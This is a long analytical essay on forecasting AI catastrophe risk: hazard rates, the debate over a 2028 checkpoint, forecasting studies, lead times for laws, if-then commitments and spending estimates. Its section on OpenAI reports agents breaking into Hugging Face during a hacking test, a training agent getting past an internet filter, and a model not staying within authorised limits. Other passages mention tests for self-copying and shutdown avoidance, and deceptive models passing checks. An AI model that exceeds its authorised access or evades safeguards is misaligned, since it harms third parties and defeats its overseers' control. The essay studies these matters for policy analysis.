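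A constant rate suits something like a large meteorite strike, which is about as likely in one year as in another. If the rate is known, a quiet year doesn't change the risk over the next ten years. A rising rate suits a technology that becomes more capable and spreads to more users every year, so the risk is greater after two quiet years than it was before them. A peaked rate suits the view that AI is most likely to cross a dangerous threshold while the computing power behind it is growing very fast. Once that growth slows, AI crosses fewer new thresholds each year, and the rate falls.

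The table uses invented rates to compare the three. Each ten-year figure assumes that no catastrophe has happened before the period begins.

| Hazard rate | Chance of no catastrophe in 2027 and 2028 | Risk over ten years from the start of 2027 | From the start of 2029 | From the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 2% a year | 96% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Rising: 1% in 2027 and one point more each year | 97% | 43% | 54% | 71% |
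| Peaked: 2% in 2027, 4% in 2028, 6% in 2029 and 2030, 4% in 2031, 2% in 2032, then 1% | 94% | 25% | 22% | 10% |

All three curves make it very likely that 2027 and 2028 will pass without a catastrophe, so that outcome gives almost no reason to prefer one curve over another. But at the start of 2029, the next decade is more dangerous than the last forecast suggested if the rising curve is right. If the peaked curve is right, the risk has fallen slightly, and most of the decline will come after 2032.

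In practice nobody knows the annual rate of catastrophe, so years without one are some evidence about it. If someone thinks constant rates of 20% and 1% a year are equally likely, two quiet years should lower her confidence in the higher rate from 50% to about 40%. This is the best version of the sceptic's case, but it depends on 20% being a very high rate. If she were choosing between 2% and 1%, two quiet years would barely change her view.

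### A better year to check

Several of Valentine's critics had something like the peaked curve in mind, though none of them drew it. Habryka thought the important moment would come when companies could no longer improve AI simply by spending more. Until then, they could buy a larger share of the chips the world already knew how to produce. After that, they would have to expand global chip production and find better algorithms, and progress might slow markedly.

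Another commenter under *Consider chilling out in 2028* expected growth in spending to be slowing by mid-2028, and growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030, unless AI had transformed the world by then. He thought better algorithms would not make up the difference, because companies mostly find them by running more experiments on more computers. In his view, skilled researchers are scarce, many of them working in parallel achieve less than one might hope, and paying them more does not make them think faster. He therefore suggested 2032, or perhaps 2034, as a more reasonable year for everyone to pause and compare their views, though he doubted that a shared date was worth much.

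A further comment gave a similar timetable, in which the rapid growth paid for by investors would run out between 2027 and 2029 and the effect would show in AI models between 2028 and 2030. But AI might also advance through "test-time learning", in which a system in use keeps changing its own internal weights as it gains experience. That is a research problem with no timetable, though if everyone was working on it and it had still not appeared by 2028, this would be some sign that it was hard. A quiet 2030 would therefore be good evidence about what computing power alone can do, but weaker evidence about AI in general.

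These comments date from mid-2025, and some of their assumptions are out of date. Spending had not slowed by 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% higher than the year before. One commenter had called fast-growing revenue at AI companies an early sign that no slowdown was coming before 2028, but warned that investors' money might be behind much of it. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). A slowdown around 2030 is still possible, but these figures don't suggest that it will come early.

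The claim about researchers looks weaker than it did. It depended on humans continuing to do the research, but METR now attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. A company can add AI researchers by running more copies of them. A shortage of chips would still hold them back, because they need computing power to run and to test their ideas, but algorithmic progress may not slow on the same schedule as the growth in computing power.

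The end of 2028 is still a poor test of the danger, because a quiet year would not much surprise most worried people. The case for using 2032 or 2034 is still reasonable but less secure. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the riskiest years may come sooner than the commenters thought, or the rate may not fall after 2030. As a test of predicted dates alone, the end of 2028 is more useful than it was when Valentine wrote, because more forecasters now expect a definite milestone before then.

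A Bayesian doesn't strictly need a checkpoint. The commenter who suggested 2032 or 2034 also expected people to make large updates throughout the following five years, and another urged everyone to change their minds immediately, then adjust slightly as evidence came in. Valentine wanted a date so that people would commit in advance, as investors do with stop-loss orders. If he was right about the community's mood, a date is useful in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't capture.

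### Testing the distress hypothesis

Valentine suggested one way to check his distress hypothesis, though he called the test slow and noisy. If distress pulls forecasts towards early dates, forecasters should keep finding, on average, that AI will take longer than they had thought.

The forecasts have instead moved both later and earlier. In the comments, Kokotajlo said that his dates had moved about a year later over the previous twelve months, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically", because they had not been getting later from 2020 to 2024. His dates moved later again at the end of 2025, then earlier during 2026. From 2004 to 2007, another commenter expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. He had moved away from this forecast by about 2018, because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and returned to it after seeing GPT-3.5.

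Revisions in both directions count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which people choose a date out of fear and then repeatedly have to move it later. An unbiased forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, since if she could, she would make it now. We would therefore expect people responding to news to move their dates sometimes earlier and sometimes later.

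Revisions in both directions do not rule out a bias toward early dates, because a forecaster who is always two years too early will still move her dates back and forth as news arrives. The 2026 revisions could also turn out to be too early, and nobody can know that before the dates pass. But it would be a mistake to treat later dates as proof that the alarm was false and earlier dates as proof that it has returned, because revisions can't support a hypothesis that would fit any revision.

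Distress might also make people overestimate how likely AI is to kill everyone once it arrives, or determine which forecasts they pass on to their friends. Kokotajlo's revisions concern dates, so they are not evidence about either effect. One commenter described himself as grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet said he expected AGI much later than they did. Valentine thought this was only slight evidence against his own account, because most kinds of trauma do not make people fear AI.

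Another commenter proposed a more promising test, which could be run before 2028. It compares how much attention a subject gets with how much it matters. Timelines excite anyone drawn to stories of doom, but in his view they matter less to reducing the risk than their popularity suggests. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is useful and has little emotional pull. Valentine's account fits people who spend their time on timelines but not those who work on interpretability. The commenter's impression was that both groups exist and that the first is probably the majority, but he had not counted anyone. Someone choosing a career would also say that timelines matter a great deal.

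### What sceptics and worried experts expected to learn by 2030

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether near-term events could settle the disagreement about long-term risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than this report's because it excludes a world where people survive under AI control.

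The project ran for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts and chose four for longer work. For each, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their forecast of catastrophe would then be.

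The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, because each side could describe the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. People in adversarial collaborations often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects, and only about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, though another 41% said it was complicated.

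One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the worried group would worry less if it did not, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

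In the report's illustration, a worried person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks there is a one in five chance of some reassuring event. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The event would change her view a lot, but it probably won't happen, so she expects to learn only a little. The sceptics were limited in another way. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later moving above 1%, because the average of her possible future beliefs has to equal her present one.

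Rosenberg and colleagues measured each question separately, so several surprises together might close more of the gap. They also allowed that the project might have missed the best questions. The exact figure of 5% deserves little weight because it comes from 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement. But the participants were strongly encouraged to find decisive questions, and had two more years than a 2028 test would allow. It would be odd if the absence of a catastrophe in 2028 by itself closed more of the gap than the questions they chose.

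The sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought that by 2100 AI would probably be better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the worried group gave 40%. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics already expected an uneventful 2028, so it would not lower their 30% estimate.

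The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some older forecasts from its 2022 tournament, where it had found the sceptics, rather than from the collaboration. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

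These results weaken any claim that sceptics deserve more trust because they forecast the near future better. They are also some evidence against the idea that forecasters usually expect AI too soon, though many on the panel were professional forecasters with no connection to the community Valentine was describing. They do little to settle who is right about 2100. Two groups with very different views of the danger had similar records after three years, as one would expect if near-term results say little about that danger.

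### Evidence about the danger itself

"Relax later" also mentioned plain signs that a catastrophe was on its way. These could be more informative than the bare fact that none had happened, provided they concern what AI would do and whether people could stop it. The most direct evidence would be a superintelligence that arrived and did no harm even though nobody had solved the problem of controlling it. A commenter compared waiting for this to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The observations below could come earlier:

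- **Dangerous abilities in independent tests.** If capable evaluators looked hard for an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and found none by the end of 2028, that would be better evidence than a quiet year. It would be strongest if AI had become much more capable in other ways in the meantime.
- **Attempts to gain power.** Demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, along with the development of lethal technologies, were among the things most likely to move the sceptics, who put little weight on theory. The details would matter, because an AI could "resist shutdown" in some trivial way that met the wording of a question and worried nobody.
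- **Progress in alignment**, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The worried group's best questions were mostly about this. A good test result counts only if a dangerous system would have failed. If safe systems pass 95% of the time and deceptive ones pass 80% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and should reassure people very little.
- **How much computing power advanced AI needs.** If the first superintelligences could run only on huge, tightly connected groups of machines, there would be few of them, and people would have more time to adapt. Random Developer feared the opposite, that a university group might add the missing abilities to an existing model for under $5,000. Governments would then have little hope of controlling who had them.
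- **Whether AI speeds up its own development.** In 2025 one commenter said he would be encouraged if algorithmic progress slowed down despite the wide use of ever better coding software, because this would suggest that AI could improve itself only slowly. On METR's judgement, at Anthropic the opposite has happened.
- **How governments and companies respond.** Three worried participants lowered their forecasts in 2023 for this reason, though AI itself had not become any safer. If the response later weakened, the same reasoning would require them to raise their forecasts again, even after a year without any disaster.

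Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of capability were weak cruxes for both sides of the collaboration. Yet most people would look at these to judge whether 2028 felt much like 2025.

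## When protective work has to start

Whether work on dangers after 2028 can wait depends on how long the work takes, and we can't learn that from any forecast of AI progress. This matters because one defense of relaxing now relies on delaying that work.

### The latest safe start

The lead time of a protective measure is the number of years from starting it to its working. The latest safe start follows by subtraction:

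latest start = deadline − lead time

The deadline for protective work is the date when the chance of being too late reaches the limit the planner has stated. It is usually much earlier than the median forecast date.

Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous AI system a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040, and the measure that would protect against it takes five years to put in place. If she wants a 90% chance of being in time, the measure has to work by the end of 2030, so she had to start by the end of 2025. If she instead counts back five years from her median date of 2040, she starts at the end of 2035 and has a 50% chance of being too late.

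A colleague has an earlier median, 2035, but is more certain of it and gives the system a 10% chance by the end of 2032. By the same rule, he can wait until the end of 2027, two years longer than she could. The start date depends on the early tail of the forecast, which people can disagree about even when they agree on the median.

A later forecast justifies a later start if the early tail also moves later. If she made all her dates three years later, her latest start would become the end of 2028. "Relax now" is right to that extent. But an uneventful 2028 would usually move the tail by less. Suppose she had given the system a 6% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and 15% by the end of 2032. When 2028 ends without it, she drops the 6% and rescales the rest, which leaves a little under 10% by the end of 2032. Her deadline has moved two years later, so her latest start is now the end of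 2027, which has already passed.

Missing the date is no reason to give up. She gives a 40% chance that the system arrives in the ten years after 2030, so each further year of delay adds about four percentage points, on average, to the chance of being too late. The true chance may be higher, because the point of no return that Kokotajlo described could come before the system arrives, and because projects overrun.

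### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act gives one measured lead time. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and member states agree on the text | 2 years 7 months |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI begin to apply | 3 years 9 months |
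| August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models acquire duties | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties for many high-risk uses begin, postponed from August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin, postponed from August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

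General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law postponing the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to begin. The count also leaves out earlier preparation, such as the white paper on regulating AI that the Commission published in February 2020.

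A law that started in mid-November 2026 and moved at the speed of the EU AI Act would become enforceable in February 2032. That is only eight months before October 2032, the date by which Metaculus's median forecast in July gave even odds of the "first general AI system" arriving. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the law would be years late. Other legislatures can move faster than the EU, which has to satisfy 27 countries, and most can pass a short law within weeks in an emergency. But the Act was not an emergency measure, and a forecaster who expects AGI in the 2040s would be unlikely to ask for emergency legislation.

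Companies can build some safeguards much more quickly. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027 because this was a research problem. It met the goal on 6 October, after seven and a half months, though Anthropic judged the result itself. A forecast that leaves no time for a law can therefore still leave a company ample time to build a safeguard.

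### Is a 1% chance enough?

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that even a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade makes the risk credible enough to call for urgent research and precautions. He thinks superintelligence is only a matter of time, because nothing in principle prevents it, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of its arriving within five years. He argues that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that people could gradually lose their power to AI even without sudden jumps in ability. He leaves open what form the research and precautions should take, because he is answering people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all.

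His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, so the chance of a catastrophe is smaller. A rough calculation shows how much rests on the figure. Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, q the chance that it then kills everyone, and r the share of that risk that some measure removes. With eight billion people alive,

expected lives saved = p × q × r × 8 billion

If p is 1%, q is 20% (borrowed from Christiano's estimate for a similar technology), and a research programme removes one hundredth of the risk (r), the programme saves 160,000 lives on average. If it costs $1 billion, that is $6,250 a life. If p is a hundred times smaller, the cost rises to $625,000 a life, still far below the $10 million or more that US government agencies commonly use as the value of preventing one death. So 1% is not really a threshold. A cheap and useful measure can be worth taking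 at a much lower probability, while a measure that removes none of the risk is not worth taking at any probability.

One commenter denied both p and r. He thought the chance in any single decade was far below 1%. Language models were not evidence against this, in his view, because they cannot assess what they lack and then learn it efficiently. He also thought AI safety was not neglected, because companies and governments already take it seriously, and not tractable, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist and politicians who don't know what to regulate could only ban AI research altogether.

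The philosopher replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that has already had startling progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The commenter answered with Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against "exaggerated ideas" about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine. Computing was moving fast then too, yet the first general-purpose digital computer, ENIAC, came about a century later. But the philosopher asks only for a 1% chance of rapid progress, and Lovelace's contemporaries could have accepted that while being 99% sure of hitting an obstacle soon. Another commenter reached a similar figure without relying on recent progress. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a century, spreading that chance evenly gives 2.5% per decade, and he thought even a fifth of this, 0.5%, was worth worrying about.

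A more sceptical participant objected that a 2% forecast for the decade cannot be tested. He is right that the decade itself would not test it. If no catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio between his own example of 0.002% and the 2% forecast is only about 1.02, which hardly favours one over the other. Someone who forecasts 0.002% therefore cannot expect to be proved right either.

The philosopher said that he did not know enough about safety research to reply about r. This part of his case is weaker, but it is easier to defend in 2026 than the commenter allowed, because researchers can test safeguards on existing models that already do some of the dangerous things, such as breaking into computers. Whether the results will carry over to a superintelligence is much less certain.

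### The case for waiting

Even a planner who accepts all this might prefer to wait, because rules written early may aim at the wrong thing. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to write those rules in the middle of the negotiations. The Washington Post, in an editorial summarised in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, argued that people who work on AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become" and cannot say how society will adapt. The Post feared that their warnings could push Congress to overregulate a promising technology, and called for patience.

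The lost benefits could include lives as well as money. About 60 million people die each year. If a slowdown delayed by one year medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die, nearly four times the number saved in the example above. The example is hypothetical, but anyone who multiplies small probabilities by billions of lives to argue for caution must also count the expected deaths from delay. Politicians also warn about falling behind a rival. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, accepted the need for guardrails but said the country must not lose its edge over China.

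Waiting also brings better information. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed questions. A regulator who wrote a rule that month would have had very little evidence to use. Six months later, METR had seen far more of the company's data and could estimate how fast progress was accelerating.

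Later work may also be more productive, because researchers in 2030 will have better tools and will be able to study the systems of 2030. Anthropic's new method for finding jailbreaks, for example, is largely automated.

These are good reasons to wait, but two of the examples also support starting early. If the EU had waited for ChatGPT before starting and then moved at the same speed, the Commission would have got its powers over general-purpose models in early 2028. The EU instead started with the wrong target and corrected it, which got the Commission those powers about a year and a half earlier. METR's better information was about an acceleration that had begun a year before METR reported it.

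Governments could also do without rules until something goes wrong and then punish the people responsible. The Week quotes Thomas Claburn of The Register, who finds the warnings of extinction unpersuasive but wants laws that would put executives in jail when their models do harm. The threat of jail might make executives careful, but it works badly for a catastrophe that would leave no courts to enforce it.

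### Option value

Economists use the term "option value" for the worth of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but one who builds cannot restore the valley. The chance of learning something in the meantime is therefore a reason to favour the choice that can be undone.

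Both sides in the AI debate can appeal to irreversibility. Regulation may be hard to undo because agencies and established firms come to depend on it, while mass death or a permanent loss of control cannot be undone at all. Which consideration is stronger depends on the numbers, and a small model shows how.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and waiting a year will reveal whether it is. If the danger is real and strikes before a rule is in place to remove it, the loss is 1,000 units. A permanent rule costs 10 units whether or not it was needed. A rule that legislators can repeal after a year costs only 2 if it turns out to be unnecessary.

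| | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting, if a real danger has a 5% chance of striking during the year | Cost of waiting, if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| Rule that can be repealed | 2.8 | 6 | 21 |

If the rule is permanent, the planner should wait if the chance of disaster within the year is below about 9% and act at once if it is higher. If the rule can be repealed, that threshold falls to about 2%.

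The model overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that one year settles the question. An uneventful 2028 would settle very little about the danger itself, and the less a planner expects to learn, the less she gains by waiting. She can also choose measures that are easy to end, such as safety research, a duty to report test results, or a law that expires unless legislators renew it. There is more reason to wait before adopting a treaty, or a ban that drives an industry abroad, because these are harder to undo.

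The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition explained that AI may advance too quickly for governments to wait for a large body of evidence. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and after a sudden jump in capability it may be too late for any remedy. The 2026 edition kept the same basic framing. It did not recommend a particular policy, but noted that companies and governments were developing early-warning systems that might make the dilemma less severe.

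### Waiting for a sign instead of a date

An if-then commitment is meant to give the benefit of waiting without fixing a year. A company or government promises that if AI shows a stated dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place before development or release continues. Holden Karnofsky argued for this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 can sign the same promise, because it requires almost nothing of the second group until AI shows that ability.

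Waiting for a warning sign works only if warning time exceeds response time. Warning time is the time between an observable sign of danger and the harm. Response time covers noticing the sign, deciding what it means and getting the safeguard to work. Suppose the sign appears two years before AI becomes able to do the harm, people take six months to notice it, and the safeguard then takes a year. They have six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the warning time shrinks to one year, and the safeguard arrives six months too late unless people also respond faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes some economic models that predict a much greater speedup, with many years of progress happening in months, though other experts doubt this.

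Software security already offers a small example. When Anthropic's models find a serious flaw in someone else's software, Anthropic warns the maintainers privately and publishes the flaw after a delay. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will cut this delay from 90 days to 30 for reports sent from January 2027. The company no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find it.

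Some maintainers have missed even the old 90-day deadline. Anthropic holds reports of serious flaws that are older than that and still undisclosed, and it has given those maintainers 30 more days. AI also helps people write fixes, so response time may fall along with warning time, but it does not fall equally for all software. Anthropic expects delays with software in critical infrastructure and with flaws that require changes to internet protocols, and it will agree separate timetables for those.

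An if-then commitment lets people put off the burdensome final step, provided they have done the slow preparation beforehand, so they still need to start early.

### OpenAI at its critical threshold

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

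OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later, it began a limited release with the most dangerous abilities restricted.

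Less than seven months separated the High and Critical levels. If OpenAI had used the High level as its signal to start a project as long as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, it would not have finished before Astra reached Critical. OpenAI did act before it was certain, as a good trigger should lead a company to do, and this gained it three and a half weeks.

It is harder to credit the thresholds with the pauses. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, after the harm had happened, it announced a two-week pause in some of the training meant to prepare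 its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Something similar happened on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter. OpenAI stopped that run and, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the release is better evidence for if-then policies, because the warning sign came from a test and OpenAI acted before the public had the model. On the whole, the record shows that a leading company will stop for a while when it sees danger, but that the first sign it sees may be an actual break-in.

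### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has since changed several of its promises. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had promised to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time a model reached the third. When Anthropic released its first third-level model, it had described the abilities that would call for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a 2024 revision.

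A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because if one company stops and the others don't, a less careful one may release the same dangerous model. But safeguards are also most likely to be inadequate in a close race, so the new condition can cancel the pause when it is most needed.

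The policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company can meet it in two ways. A model might be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic might "observe or expect" a doubling of progress, with even greater acceleration likely to follow.

METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the line, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez's piece on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), reports a different doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the model Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Adjusted for that jump, the test scores show progress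 only 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on the redacted evidence.

Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it had in the past failed to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the system card for its model Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

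If the July models had crossed the line, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise it. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that used to take nearly eight months. A company can only detect an acceleration from benchmark scores after the research has happened, so waiting for them uses up part of its warning time. Anthropic can recover some of that time by acting on an expectation, but this makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

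The consequences of meeting the threshold are also unsettled. Rodriguez says Anthropic had planned to take specific steps by this point, including much stronger protection against theft of its models and monitoring of everything in its own AI development. In the 10 November filing, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". It had also separated its own plans from stricter industry-wide recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

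Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic nevertheless slowed down a little on its own in November. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The delay is a better example of acting in advance than either of OpenAI's long pauses, but six weeks is short. Amodei called it substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That gap also suggests that none of them would be willing to wait alone for longer than a few months.

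A law could hold all of a country's companies to the same delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he asks for legislation requiring independent testing and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress took as long as the EU, those limits would take effect in 2032. Legislators who doubt the danger could still begin now on a law that gives a regulator powers it may use only once a specified warning sign appears, so that the slow work of legislating is done before then.

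## How the horizon changes how much to spend and on what

Drafting a law that a regulator may never use costs little. Research, testing and security cost much more, so governments and donors also have to decide how much to spend in total and which years to prepare for. A forecast that puts catastrophe later affects these two decisions differently.

### Jones's estimate of the total

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates total spending much as a government would for road safety. US agencies usually value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their own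 activity, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

In his model there is a single moment of danger some years ahead, when AI either kills everyone or does not. (A loss of control that left people alive would not count.) His main case is a 1% risk ten years away. Money can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part, which brings the risk down from 1% to 0.75%, and each further year's GDP removes half of what remains. Jones gives no weight to future generations. He concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, and he then tries other dates:

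| Years until the danger | Best spending per year | Total, in years of GDP | Share of the removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.8 | 44% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 1.6 | 67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 2.0 | 76% |

If the danger is further away, annual spending falls but total spending rises, because there are more years in which to spend. Halving the risk lowers annual spending to 8.3% of GDP, a larger effect than moving the risk from ten years away to twenty. To allow for uncertainty, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks from 0 to 2% and dates from 5 to 20 years away. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

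These figures look too high by Jones's own estimates. He values removing all the removable risk at about 0.6 years of GDP, yet in his main case people spend 1.6 years of GDP to remove two-thirds of it. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix units, because its equation expresses the value of a life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods. If both are in years, the first dollar spent brings benefits worth only about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

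That result holds for a 1% risk, and many researchers think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and consistent units, his equation implies spending about 17% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, 8% if it is ten years away and 1.5% if it is twenty. The percentage falls so steeply largely because the calculation values only the remaining years of someone who is 40 today and will be 60 in twenty years. If the people at risk then are as young on average as people are now, the twenty-year figure rises to about 6%.

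The effectiveness of spending matters even more, and nobody has measured it. The safety programme example in the discussion of lead times assumed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. At Jones's rate, $1 billion of US spending would remove about 1/800 as much. The first few billion spent on a neglected problem could easily do more good than his curve implies, even if most of a tenth of GDP would be wasted. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue on similar grounds that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They rely on standard cost-benefit analysis, without the longtermist argument that gives great weight to people in the distant future.

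A later date therefore justifies spending less each year if the size of the risk stays the same, but on these numbers it doesn't justify stopping. The best reasons to spend nothing are that the risk is very small or that money cannot reduce it.

### When delay costs lives

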